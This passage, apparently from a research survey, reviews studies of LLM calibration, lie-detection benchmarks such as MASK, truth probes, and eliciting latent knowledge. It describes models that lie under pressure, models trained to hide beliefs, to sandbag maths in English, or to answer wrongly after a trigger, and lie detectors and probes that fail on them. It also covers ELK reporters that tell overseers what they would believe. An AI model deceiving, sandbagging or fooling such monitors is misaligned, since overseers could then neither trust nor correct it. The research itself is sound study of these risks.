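Pretraining lowers a model's average loss, which is −ln p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability the model gave to the text y that followed x. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly B-confidence-calibrated exactly when no adjustment from a certain family would lower this loss. Each adjustment multiplies the probability of every string in the top class by a factor that depends only on the model's confidence in that class, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1.

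In the example about dates, the top year gets 0.30 and is right 45% of the time. Multiplying the probability of every string that names it by 1.91 and rescaling gives

(0.30 × 1.91) / (0.30 × 1.91 + 0.70) ≈ 0.45

The part of the loss that depends on this confidence falls from

−(0.45 ln 0.30 + 0.55 ln 0.70) ≈ 0.738

to

−(0.45 ln 0.45 + 0.55 ln 0.55) ≈ 0.688

The same kind of adjustment to the top decade can't lower the loss, because its 0.80 already matches how often it is right.

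Correcting the probabilities for years also makes the model slightly overconfident about decades. The other nine years in the top decade had a total probability of 0.50, which the rescaling reduces to 0.39. The decade now gets 0.45 + 0.39 = 0.84, but it is still right only 80 times in 100.

The theorem holds for any grouping, but it doesn't explain why a real model would be calibrated under one. To explain that, Nakkiran and colleagues offer a conjecture about base models, which have had only pretraining. They assume that if a model could easily learn an adjustment that lowers its loss, it will already have learned it during pretraining. Earlier work has proved only a weaker version of this.

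The conjecture also needs an account of which adjustments are easy. A model writes one token at a time, so to make an answer of 1987 more likely in every wording, it has to change the probabilities of its first token. The size of the change depends on the model's confidence in 1987, so the model needs an estimate of that confidence before it writes anything. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if a model has such estimates at every point in its answer, a small extra computation is enough to make the adjustment. They don't prove that training would find that computation.

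They therefore expect a base model to be calibrated under B if the model can easily learn to predict, from the question alone, which class its own answer will fall in, even if it doesn't know which class is correct. The evaluation questions must also resemble the training text. They wouldn't necessarily expect calibration on TruthfulQA, for example, because it targets common misconceptions.

### Experiments on base and post-trained models

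Nakkiran and colleagues tested this in over 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2) and two sets of factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). They sampled 50 answers to each question at temperature 1. The prompts asked for a short answer, a full sentence, or a chain of thought, in which the model reasons step by step before answering. For factual questions, another language model extracted a short answer from each full sentence and judged which answers were equivalent. For most of the mathematics problems, software extracted the final answers and compared them as strings.

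Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with fewer than a billion parameters. More accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Calibration held for both short answers and full sentences. This supports grouping by meaning, since a full sentence can be worded in many ways and the total probability of all the wordings still matched how often the answer was right. But calibration is an average over questions, so a model could still give the same answer different confidences in the two styles.

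Models trained further to follow instructions were often miscalibrated, usually by being overconfident. In a comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B, the base version and a version trained to imitate example answers were better calibrated than a version also trained on which of two answers people preferred. This result fits the conjecture, because preference training, unlike the other two kinds, doesn't minimize the loss in the theorem.

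Chain of thought disrupted calibration on mathematics. Base models became underconfident because their most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the samples. Suppose 60 of 100 chains reach the right number and the other 40 reach various wrong ones. The model's confidence is 0.60, but if its most common answer is right on nearly all such problems, its confidence should be close to 1. Post-trained models that reasoned first were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct-2. According to the conjecture, reasoning interferes with calibration because the model can't predict beforehand which answer its reasoning will reach.

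The researchers tested that explanation more directly by training small add-ons for five Qwen2.5 base models. Each add-on was trained to predict the distribution of its model's final answers to a GSM8K problem from the problem alone. Where the add-on predicted this distribution well, the model was also well calibrated. This is good evidence for the conjecture, though it comes from one family of models and one set of problems.

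### The same grouping with different readouts

Calibration results depend on how confidence is measured as well as on how answers are grouped. In *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested five commercial models available in early 2026. They sampled 50 answers per question, had GPT-5.4 group them by meaning, and used the most common answer's share of the sample as the model's confidence in that answer. They also asked the models to state their confidence as a percentage with each answer. Calibration error here means the average gap between confidence and accuracy, after sorting questions into ten bins by confidence. The table gives their results on SimpleQA.

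| Model | Accuracy | Error, stated confidence | Error, share of samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.336 | 0.515 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.482 | 0.203 | 0.345 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.609 | 0.377 | 0.172 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.229 | 0.606 | 0.349 |
| Mistral Large | 0.260 | 0.602 | 0.512 |

Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first by stated confidence and third by share of samples. Part of the difference may be due to how Wang and colleagues processed the stated percentages. They averaged these over all 50 replies, including replies that didn't give the most common answer, so the average isn't a confidence in that answer. They also counted a reply as 100% confident if their software couldn't find a percentage in it.

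Using the most common answer's share as its confidence also biases the confidence upward, because the same samples both pick the answer and measure its share. If a model is evenly split between two answers, the more common one will get an average of 28 out of 50 samples, or a confidence of 0.56. With ten samples, the average confidence is 0.62. For the figures in the table, Wang and colleagues therefore used half of the samples to choose the answer and the other half to measure its share. Splitting the samples never raised the calibration error and lowered it by at most 0.02, so the bias explains little of these models' overconfidence.

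### Whether confidence follows the evidence

A model can be calibrated under a well-chosen grouping even if its confidence ignores the evidence in its prompt, much as the estimator discussed earlier ignored the answer. In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) asked models, before they answered, how likely they were to be correct given the evidence they had. Suppose a model diagnoses cases correctly 20% of the time from the patient's history alone and 100% of the time when it also has the biopsy. If it answers each case both ways, always with a confidence of 0.60, it is calibrated, because 60% of its answers are right. But its confidence didn't change when it got the biopsy, and it should have risen by 0.80.

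They call a confidence "evidence-state calibrated" if it is calibrated and changes by as much as the chance of success does when the evidence changes. They prove that the mean squared error of a confidence is the sum of two parts, the error in each problem's average and the error in how confidence changes between versions of the same problem. Ordinary calibration doesn't limit the second part. In the biopsy example, the first part is zero and the second is 0.4² = 0.16.

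One test case from a set of US medical licensing exam questions describes a newborn with Hirschsprung disease, in which nerve cells are missing from part of the bowel. Given only the history, Qwen3.5-9B got the diagnosis right in 2 of 10 attempts, and its confidence was 0.96. Adding an X-ray raised its score to 4 of 10 and its confidence to 0.99. Adding the biopsy raised them to 10 of 10 and 1.00. Li, Shung and Stadie then trained the model's confidence to match its success rates on many versions of each training problem. Afterward, its confidence was 0.50 from the history, 0.51 with the X-ray and 0.97 with the biopsy.

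Adjusting a model's confidence to improve its calibration can make that confidence follow the evidence less well. On hospital cases, a standard rescaling of Qwen3.8-27B's confidence lowered its mean squared error from 0.127 to 0.099, but also lowered the correlation between changes in confidence and changes in success from 0.353 to 0.286. Training on many versions of each problem improved both measures, with an error of 0.080 and a correlation of 0.447.

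In these experiments, the model's confidence attaches to the proposition that it will answer correctly from this evidence. The trained model's 0.51 is therefore not its credence that the baby has Hirschsprung disease, and a different model given the same X-ray could rightly give a different number.

### Long answers

A biography makes many claims, so anyone measuring calibration on biographies has to decide how to divide them. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, divided the same biographies into sentences and into single claims. GPT-4o's biographies averaged 5.4 sentences and 24.3 claims, and 53% of the sentences and 79% of the claims were correct. The calibration error of its stated confidence was 0.28 for sentences and 0.09 for claims.

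A sentence is correct only if every claim in it is correct. If each sentence contained 4.5 claims and each claim had an independent 79% chance of being right, only about 35% of sentences would be fully correct. The actual share is higher, probably because errors tend to occur in the same sentences. The comparison isn't exact, since the researchers dropped subjective claims but kept every sentence. As in the preface paradox, confidence in each claim doesn't determine confidence in all of them together.

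Dividing text more finely doesn't always improve calibration. For another readout, Bouchard and colleagues turned each sentence or claim into a question, asked the model each one several times, and counted how often the answers matched exactly. GPT-4o's error was 0.44 for claims and 0.09 for sentences, the reverse of the earlier pattern. Exact matching counts different wordings of the same answer as different answers, which lowers confidence. This probably made confidence far too low for claims and, by chance, about right for sentences.

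Averaging confidence over a whole response can hide calibration errors. Suppose a response makes two claims, and the model gives 0.9 to the false one and 0.1 to the true one. The average confidence is 0.5 and half of the claims are true, so the response looks perfectly calibrated although both confidences are badly wrong. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) reports real cases of this. When Mistral-7B judged each claim in its biographies in context, its calibration error was 0.25 for claims and 0.08 for whole responses.

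There are also many ways to divide a text into claims. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) applied several methods to the same biographies and got different numbers of claims and different accuracy scores. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) uses the example of a text stating that France is in Europe and that, as of 2026, it has 64.5 million people, excluding overseas departments. One system divides this text into four claims and another into two. If only the year is wrong, the text could score 3/4 under the first system and 1/2 under the second. The first system also produces the claim "France has population of 64.5 million", which can't be checked properly without a date and a territory.

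Splitting can remove part of the content as well. Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) note in *MedSNIP* that if "A because B" becomes two claims, a checker can approve both and miss that B doesn't cause A. They regrouped 5,755 claims, which earlier researchers had split from 276 medical answers, into 2,524 longer units that keep such links. For 4.9% of these units, even the full wording didn't determine which proposition to score, because the verdict depended on whether the annotators judged the statement in general or for the particular patient.

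Repeating trivial claims can also make a model look better calibrated. *Core* (2024) points out that a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect accuracy score by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times. Calibration scores can be inflated in the same way. If a model gives ten hard claims a confidence of 0.8 and gets five right, its calibration error is 0.30. Adding 90 trivial claims, all true and all held with full confidence, reduces the error to 0.03. *Core* proposes counting only claims that are informative and unique, but deciding whether a claim is unique again requires a rule for when two sentences express the same proposition.

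Claims are still a reasonable unit. When Bouchard and colleagues had a second model regrade a sample of GPT-4o's output, the two graders agreed on 92% of claims and 83% of sentences. The researchers also checked 410 claims by hand and found only one that misreported the original text.

### What a calibration report has to state

A calibration report needs to state the rule for grouping outputs and who or what applied it. The wording of the rule can matter. Xia and colleagues gave their judge "Paris" and "The capital of France" as an example of equivalent answers. This is reasonable for most questions, but not for "What is the capital of France?" The report should also give the judge's error rate. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) reports how often one group contains both an answer that matches the key and one that doesn't. It also builds a finer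 and a coarser grouping from the judges' range of estimates. Reporting calibration under both would show how much the result depends on borderline cases.

Researchers must also report the readout, the number of samples, and whether they tested only the top answer. They must describe the questions and the prompt, including any evidence in it, because, as Dixon notes, even the total probability of all phrases with the same meaning may depend on the prompt. For long answers, they must state how they divided the text and which claims they left out.

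Wang and colleagues' result for Claude Opus 4.6 could be stated briefly: on 4,290 SimpleQA questions, with 50 samples per question and GPT-5.4 grouping the answers by meaning, the most common answer had an average share of 0.835 and was right 48% of the time. A complete report would also give the prompt, the sampling settings and GPT-5.4's error rate at grouping.

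## Lie detection and truth probes

Calibration compares a model's confidence with the facts, but whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes. Someone who sincerely says that Sydney is the capital of Australia is mistaken but not lying. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) defines lying as making a statement S that differs from one's belief B, in order to make someone believe S. To apply this definition, a researcher needs a rule for when S and B are the same. If S and B were compared as strings, a model that believed "Paris is the capital of France" would count as lying when it told someone "France's capital is Paris".

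### A claim affirmed in one wording and denied in another

Suppose an investigator questions a model that keeps a company's accounts. The model answers "yes" to "Does Lind own the warehouse?" and "no" to "Does the warehouse belong to Lind?" A truth probe gives a score of 0.9 to "Lind owns the warehouse" and 0.2 to "The warehouse belongs to Lind".

On the sentence view, the model has two separate beliefs, and each answer matches the belief about its own sentence, so the model has neither lied nor contradicted itself. On the paraphrase view, there is only one proposition, so at least one of the probe's numbers is wrong. If the model believes that Lind owns the warehouse and says "no" to mislead, it is lying. If it has no settled belief, it is inconsistent, and neither answer is a lie.

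The possible-worlds view treats this pair in the same way, and it also covers consequences. A model that believes Lind owns the warehouse also believes that Lind owns some property, so it could lie by denying that. This is sensible for easy consequences but awkward for hard ones, because on this view nobody can believe that 2,021 is prime. A model that says it is prime therefore asserts something it disbelieves, and only its lack of intent to deceive keeps the error from being a lie. A defender of fragments could call both answers about the warehouse sincere, but only by putting two very similar questions in different fragments. A pluralist would say that the two questions are the same for the investigator's purpose, which is to find out who owns the warehouse.

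If the probe gives 0.9 to both sentences, the views agree that the model has denied a sentence it believes, which is a lie under any of the rules if it meant to deceive. Telling the two cases apart requires a measure of belief that doesn't rely on the suspect answer. The Minimal Assent Connection of Hofweber and colleagues can't provide one, because it calculates credence from how likely the model is to say "yes" or "no", and so works only for models that don't lie. A model that believes a claim but almost always denies it would get a credence near 0, and its lies would look sincere.

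### How MASK measures belief

Ren and colleagues get around this by asking the model again when it has no reason to lie. Each of their 1,500 examples is built on a statement with one value left open, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to state a false value, for example in a press statement. Separately, a neutral prompt asks for the value three times. If the value is yes or no, two further questions ask about related details. Another language model extracts the value from each reply, and a program compares the results. The automatic verdicts agreed with the researchers' own labels 86.4% of the time on 150 examples labeled by hand.

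All wordings that give the same value count as one answer, so this is a version of the paraphrase rule. Whether the model counts as honest also depends on which value is left open. If a model correctly believes that the poverty rate was 11.4% but tells a user it was 8%, it contradicts its belief about the rate. But if the open value is whether the rate was above 5%, the same reply agrees with its belief, and the model counts as honest.

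If a model's neutral answers disagree, Ren and colleagues classify it as having no belief, and nothing it says under pressure counts as a lie. They don't state how many cases this affects, but their accuracy figures give an upper limit, because cases without a consistent belief count as inaccurate, according to the blog post *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*. These cases make up at most 18% of the examples that test belief for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 37% for o3-mini and 77% for Llama 3.2 1B. The real shares are lower because the inaccurate cases also include false beliefs.

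Cases where a model contradicts itself stay in the total, so inconsistency improves its score. The main honesty score is 1 minus the share of lies, which is 0.87 for Llama 3.2 1B and 0.73 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Yet Llama gave a clearly honest answer in only 14% of examples, compared with 48% for Claude. A model that contradicted itself on every neutral question would get a nearly perfect score. The LessWrong forum post *smarter models lie less* makes the same objection and reports that a version of Claude 4 Sonnet had reached 95% on this score.

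In a LessWrong discussion of *The MASK Benchmark*, one of its creators replied that dropping different examples for each model might make comparisons unfair. That worry is reasonable, but the score without those examples seems more informative. Ren and colleagues report that score in an appendix. Larger models still tend to lie more by this measure, though the correlation is weaker. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives both the ordinary score and one that counts only cases where the model's knowledge can be identified.

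The consistency check is also fairly lenient. For numerical values, a model only has to give the same answer each time it is asked the same question. Faghih and colleagues found conflicting answers in up to 47% of their sets of paraphrases, so checking several wordings would probably find fewer beliefs and therefore fewer lies.

But inconsistency under rewording might be a sign of deception. In *Think Before You Lie* (2026), models chose between honest and deceptive options in dilemmas. When the prompt was paraphrased, their honest choices mostly stayed the same, while their deceptive ones often flipped to honest. If a model simply held a different belief for each wording, there would be no obvious reason for the changes to favor honesty. However, if honest choices are more common overall, random changes would also flip a larger share of deceptive choices than of honest ones.

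### Beliefs that change with the context

MASK assumes that a model under pressure still believes what it said in the neutral conversation. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* describes a case where this may be false. When a system prompt told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, the researchers found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They conclude that the first prompt probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case its claim to be Qwen was false but sincere.

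Gemini seemed to treat many of the MASK scenarios as fiction. In one, it played a secret service agent who had to tell the President whether some documents were secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro described the agent's rigid posture and steady voice before assuring the President that everything was safe. MASK would count this as dishonest, even though a novelist who wrote the same scene wouldn't be lying.

Researchers disagree about the context in which a model must believe its statement is false for the statement to count as a lie. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, require the model to know that it is lying in the context where it lies. They note that some earlier work, including the benchmark Liars' Bench, accepts a contrary belief in any context. In the Liars' Bench data used by *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), a reply is a lie if the model was told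 to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. Another part of the benchmark, described in *Telling FIBS* (2026), uses models trained to answer wrongly only after a trigger, such as a man's first name at the start of the prompt. Such a model might know that its answer is false, but it might instead have learned to respond to the trigger automatically, or come to believe that the name changes which answer is right.

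Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute wanted better evidence of belief, so they trained models to hide something, such as a belief that the user is a woman. When asked to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, one of these models wrote "je suis allée", with the feminine ending. When asked directly about the user's gender, it denied having any information, although its reasoning stated that the user was female.

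The translation and the denial share no wording, so the sentence view does not easily explain why they conflict. The model used the information that the user is a woman to choose a verb ending, which is the kind of evidence that Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use requires. Cooney and colleagues trained two base models on examples they had selected because the belief appeared in the written reasoning. On tasks outside the training data where gender mattered, the models behaved as intended in 60% and 78% of cases, and this behavior is better evidence than the reasoning alone.

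### Asserting a sentence and reading it aloud

A lie also has to be an assertion. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though both halves may be true. The first half is about the weather and the second is about the speaker, so they express different propositions under all the rules. The usual explanation is that someone who asserts that it is raining presents themselves as believing it. Someone who reads "It is raining" from a worksheet doesn't, so they can go on to say that they don't believe it.

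*Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao et al., 2026) tested 12 models on 200 sentences of this kind, each spoken by a character called Robin. The models generally found them less sensible than ordinary sentences but more sensible than contradictions such as "The side gate is closed, but it isn't." Paraphrasing the second half or inserting other material made little difference for most models. But when Robin was reading the first half from a worksheet, the models accepted the sentence more often, by 53 percentage points when they reasoned first and 40 when they didn't. For ordinary sentences in the same setting, the increases were 6 and 15 points.

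So these judgments depend more on what Robin is doing with the words than on the words themselves. A lie detector needs to make the same distinction, because a model may produce a false sentence without lying, as when it translates a text or writes a line in a play.

Further tests suggest that the models were partly applying a memorized rule. Moore's name appeared in more than 89% of the written reasoning from the Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5. Zheng and colleagues also asked the models what Robin would say in various situations. In one, she has good evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but believes it isn't. Most models predicted that she would follow her belief and say it wasn't safe, and they ruled out "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is." Yet when asked what situation might lead someone to say that sentence, many of the same models accepted Robin's situation. The models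 may have learned that assertions should express beliefs without consistently applying this when they interpret a speaker. The study concerns Robin's assertions, so it doesn't show that the models' own assertions express beliefs.

### Truth probes and negation

A truth probe reads a model's activations rather than its answers, so it might reveal a belief that contradicts them. If the probe scores a model's assertion as false, the model may be lying. Many lies are denials, so the probe has to work on negated statements. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained on plain statements failed on negated versions of those statements.

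A probe trained on statements like "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Italy" may learn only whether the city and country belong together. It would then score "Paris is not in France" as true and "Paris is not in Italy" as false. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found this pattern in a model's early layers. From layer 4, a probe trained on plain statements separated true ones from false ones almost perfectly. In layers 4 to 10, however, its AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning that it almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones, as if it were still scoring the claim without the "not". Such a probe, used as a lie detector, would flag honest denials and miss dishonest ones. In the middle layers, probes trained the same way transferred well.

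Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue that probes' failures on negated statements come more from the model than from the probe. They trained four kinds of probe on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes transferred on none of the topics for Llama-2-7B, on four for Llama-3.1-8B, and on all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. But Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, and a probe that barely beats chance would be useless for catching lies.

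### Truth probes and unfamiliar wording

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested whether probes can still separate true statements from false ones when their presentation changes. They used over 2,000 probes on ten models from four families. They altered the statements by adding typos and stray punctuation, reordering words the way Yoda does ("Much to learn, you still have"), negating them, or translating them into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on the altered statements, so a poor result couldn't be blamed on using probes trained only on the originals.

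They measured how unfamiliar the text was by its perplexity, which is 1 divided by the length-corrected string likelihood (the geometric mean of the token probabilities). A mean of 0.8 gives a perplexity of 1.25, and a mean of 0.1 gives a perplexity of 10. For models whose training data is public, sentences with lower perplexity resembled that data more closely.

All three methods of separating true statements from false ones reached an AUROC of at least 0.96 with Llama 3.1 8B on simple statements in their original form. The scores fell as perplexity rose. They fell at least as steeply on the exam questions that the model had answered correctly as on all the exam questions. For one kind of probe, the standardized slope was −0.67 on the correctly answered questions and −0.53 on the full set. Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge is brittle and depends on superficial resemblance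 to their training data.

Typos and odd word order may simply make sentences harder to read. A geographer who can't decipher a garbled sentence about Paris still knows where Paris is. The model's correct answers don't rule this out, because it answered the questions in their original form. It may have had the knowledge and failed to work out what the altered sentence said. For typos, punctuation and Yoda's word order, the loss was roughly proportional to the rise in perplexity, which fits this explanation as well as it fits brittle knowledge.

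The translation results are harder to explain by difficulty in reading. Translating the statements caused a larger drop without measurably raising perplexity, so the model could predict the French and Spanish text about as well as the English. But a model can predict a sentence's words without understanding it, and the translation software may have made mistakes. A better test would be to ask the model to rewrite each altered statement in plain English, then probe only the statements it rewrote correctly. If true and false statements were still hard to separate, difficulty in reading would be a much less plausible explanation.

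Negation did not hurt the performance of the non-linear probes that Haller and colleagues retrained. They therefore attribute the earlier failures to the probes, while Bao and colleagues attribute them to the models. Both may be partly right. A weaker model could separate true from false in one way for plain statements and in another way for negated ones. A probe trained on one kind of statement would then succeed on that kind but fail on the other. It would be misleading to say that such a model has a single internal signal of truth.

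### How far probes transfer

Some probes carry over to new kinds of sentence. Bao and colleagues trained probes on single claims and found that they also performed above chance on claims joined by "and" or "or" in Llama-3.1-8B, though often better with "and". Probes trained on the same data also generalized to question answering. When the researchers replaced the model's weights with random ones, AUROC fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the probes were using something the model had learned. Across 16 models, *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) found that probes with two classes transferred poorly, while one with more classes did considerably better. Some earlier failures may therefore have come from forcing probes to label every text as either true or false.

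*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports an "honesty direction" in the activations of five models that had an AUROC of at least 0.9997 on the original questions. On paraphrases of held-out questions, the AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, even when only words were substituted. Unlike Haller and colleagues, the researchers didn't retrain the classifier, so the result reflects what that classifier had learned, which was apparently to recognize the wording of its training questions.

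Role-play causes a different kind of failure. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing probes on 8,916 answers from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the probes failed to separate correct from incorrect answers, especially when both came from the same character. A probe might be tracking whether the Moon landings happened, or whether they happened according to the character. These are different propositions under every rule, but we can't tell which one a probe tracks by testing it on an ordinary assistant's statements, because the assistant's view and the truth usually agree.

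Cooney and colleagues compared four lie detectors on 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. One was a language model that read the suspect model's reasoning. Another used the probabilities of "yes" and "no" after unrelated questions. The other two were probes, including a new one that reads the model's activations when it answers "Did you lie?" When a prompt had told the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models.

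The two probes and the unrelated questions did much worse on the models trained to hide something. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 0.5. Median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52 for the older probe, from 0.85 to 0.50 for the unrelated questions, and from 0.81 to 0.65 for the new probe. Only the detector that read the reasoning did well, scoring 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had used the same kind of reasoning to confirm the hidden beliefs.

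The new probe also concerns a different proposition. "Did you lie?" is about the model's previous answer, not the user's gender, and a model could believe that the user is a woman without having any belief about whether it lied. Asking about the answer avoids the need for a separate probe for each subject, but it works only if the model keeps track of its own honesty.

Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors might help in a wider audit but can't support confident claims about what a model believes, such as being at least 95% sure that it doesn't believe it has a certain goal. Such a claim would also need to specify how to describe the goal. One of their models deliberately does badly on mathematics questions in English but answers normally in other languages. It might have a low credence in "I am bad at mathematics" and a high one in "I give wrong answers to mathematics questions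 in English". An auditor who tested only the first sentence would miss what the model was hiding.

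## Eliciting knowledge that the questioner cannot check

Researchers test truth probes and lie detectors on statements they already know to be true or false. A capable model may also represent facts that its questioners cannot check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) asks how to train a model to report those facts.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. If the AI predicts that video correctly because it has worked out what the thief will do, it seems to know that the diamond is gone, even though the video shows a diamond.

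### Two reporters that agree in training

The developers could add a component, called a reporter, that answers questions using the predictor's internal state. They would train it on simple cases in which people are sure what happened, and hope it also answers correctly in harder ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A direct translator puts the predictor's representation of the situation into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. The table shows how each would answer "Is the diamond still in the vault?"

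| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Guards stop the thief | Yes | Yes |
| The thief carries off the diamond in view of the camera | No | No |
| The thief takes the diamond and fakes the video | No | Yes |

The training data contains no convincing fakes, because people would label them wrongly, so both reporters get a perfect score. If people mislabel a few cases, the human simulator scores higher because it copies their mistakes.

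Better data helps only up to a point. A person could operate the vault, try to fool other people watching the video, and then label what really happened. A reporter that simulates those viewers would fail on this data, but one that simulates a person checking for every trick people could think of would pass. That second reporter would still miss a trick based on physics that no human understands.

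Suppose both reporters give their answers about the faked video a confidence of 0.99. The translator's confidence attaches to the proposition that the diamond is gone, and the simulator's attaches to the proposition that a person would believe it is there. These propositions are different under every rule for telling propositions apart, even though the developers asked both reporters the same question.

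### Matching the question to the model

A direct translator needs to match human questions to what the predictor represents. In one of Christiano and colleagues' examples, a person thinks of the diamond as inside the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country, while the predictor represents what is at each point in space. The translator can check which of the person's options each point falls under. If the predictor gives 0.5 to the diamond being on its pedestal, 0.3 to the floor beside it and 0.2 to a road outside, adding the first two gives the translator a confidence of 0.8 that the diamond is in the vault. This is similar to grouping output strings by meaning, except that the translator groups the predictor's states.

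That match is easy because the person's options depend only on where things are. Christiano and colleagues worry more about predictors that divide the world into categories people would find alien. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's summary of their work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

A reporter can answer the wrong question even when the concepts are familiar. Suppose the predictor tracks whether a diamond is on the pedestal and, separately, whether the owner's original stone is there. In every training case, either both are true or neither is. If a thief then swaps the stone for another real diamond, a reporter that relies on the first concept will say that the diamond is still in the vault. It isn't simulating a human, and its answer is in a sense sincere, but it has reported whether any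 diamond is there rather than whether the original is.

Philosophers faced this problem before language models existed. Chalmers recounts a thought experiment by David Lewis in which we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system and have to work out what he believes, both in his own terms and in ours. A list of a model's beliefs in its own terms might be complete and accurate but still useless to someone who wants to know about the diamond.

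Christiano and colleagues don't define knowledge, but they list signs of it that are meant to be convincing together. The question should be clearly about something in the world that has observable effects. The model should be able to predict how people use the relevant words. Some feature of its computation should also track the thing in question, and this tracking should improve the model's predictions. They restrict the problem to clear cases, so borderline uses of "diamond" don't matter. This restriction is reasonable for a stolen diamond, but it excludes many of the cases where the views about propositions disagree.

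Training may not favor the direct translator, even if it favors simpler solutions. A translator only needs to find the relevant facts in the predictor, so it could start out simpler than a human simulator, which has to model how people reason. But the translation may become more complicated as the predictor gets larger and stranger, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. Simulating a person could eventually be the simpler solution.

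### A theorem about feedback

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a result about this problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They represent training as a causal influence diagram, in which arrows show how variables affect each other, what an agent can observe before it decides, and what determines its reward. In their example, an AI receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and answers questions about the weather. Sunshine affects the measurements, but the developers don't observe it, so they can't make the reward depend on it directly.

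The agent has its own model of the environment, which assigns probabilities to the possible values of each variable. An answer y to a question about variable Y is honest if no other value is more probable according to that model:

Pr(Y = y | what the agent observes) ≥ Pr(Y = y′ | what the agent observes), for every y′

An answer is truthful if the value it gives is the actual value. When a linesman who is rarely wrong makes a mistake, a referee who relies on the call gives an honest answer that isn't truthful. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, honesty and truthfulness coincide for a sufficiently capable agent whose observations settle the answer. Rewarding true answers therefore looks like a good way to train for honesty.

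But someone has to judge which answers are true. In another of their examples, an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and an agent learns to predict correctness. Suppose the engineer labels every training example correctly but would miss certain subtle flaws in other code. An agent that reports its own best guess and an agent that predicts the engineer's verdict could both get every training example right. If nothing in the training procedure favors one of these agents over the other, it may produce either. So feedback on behavior alone can't guarantee an honest agent, even if that feedback is perfect during training.

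Predictable mistakes in the feedback make the problem worse by penalizing honesty. If the engineer reviews 100 programs and wrongly approves 5 that share the same kind of flaw, an honest agent that spots the flaw scores 95, while an agent that predicts the engineer's verdicts scores 100. Friedl and colleagues prove that every agent that gets the best possible score on such feedback is dishonest.

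The main theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It doesn't establish how likely training is to produce a dishonest agent, so a procedure that happens to favor honest agents could still work nearly every time. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that examine a model's internal states.

### What the theorem assumes about questions

In this setup, every variable has a unique name, and a question is one of those names. The agent's model contains the same variables as the environment, so an agent asked about sunshine already has a sunshine variable and can match the question to it by name. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out the problem of differing concepts.

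The setup nearly builds in the possible-worlds view. Each assignment of values to all the variables works like a possible world, and the agent spreads its probability over these assignments. Its credences therefore can't violate negation or entailment, whereas researchers have measured confidence that does in many language models.

The theorem rules out a guarantee of honest training even in the easier case where everyone agrees on the variables. Removing the assumption of shared names would add new ways to fail. Suppose the weather AI has one variable for whether direct sunlight reaches the station and another for whether the sky is mostly clear. The two have the same value in all the training reports but differ when a single cloud covers the sun. An agent that takes "Is the sun shining?" to be about the sky will then answer "yes" sincerely but wrongly. Feedback on the training reports can't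 distinguish this agent from one that understood the question.

The definition of honesty would also have to include a translation from the agent's variables to the human's. If the human's variable can be calculated from the agent's, as the diamond's location can, an honest answer could be the most probable result of that calculation, and much the same theorem should hold. If no such calculation exists, there may be no honest answer. Honesty and truthfulness could then differ even for an agent that was right about every variable in its own model.

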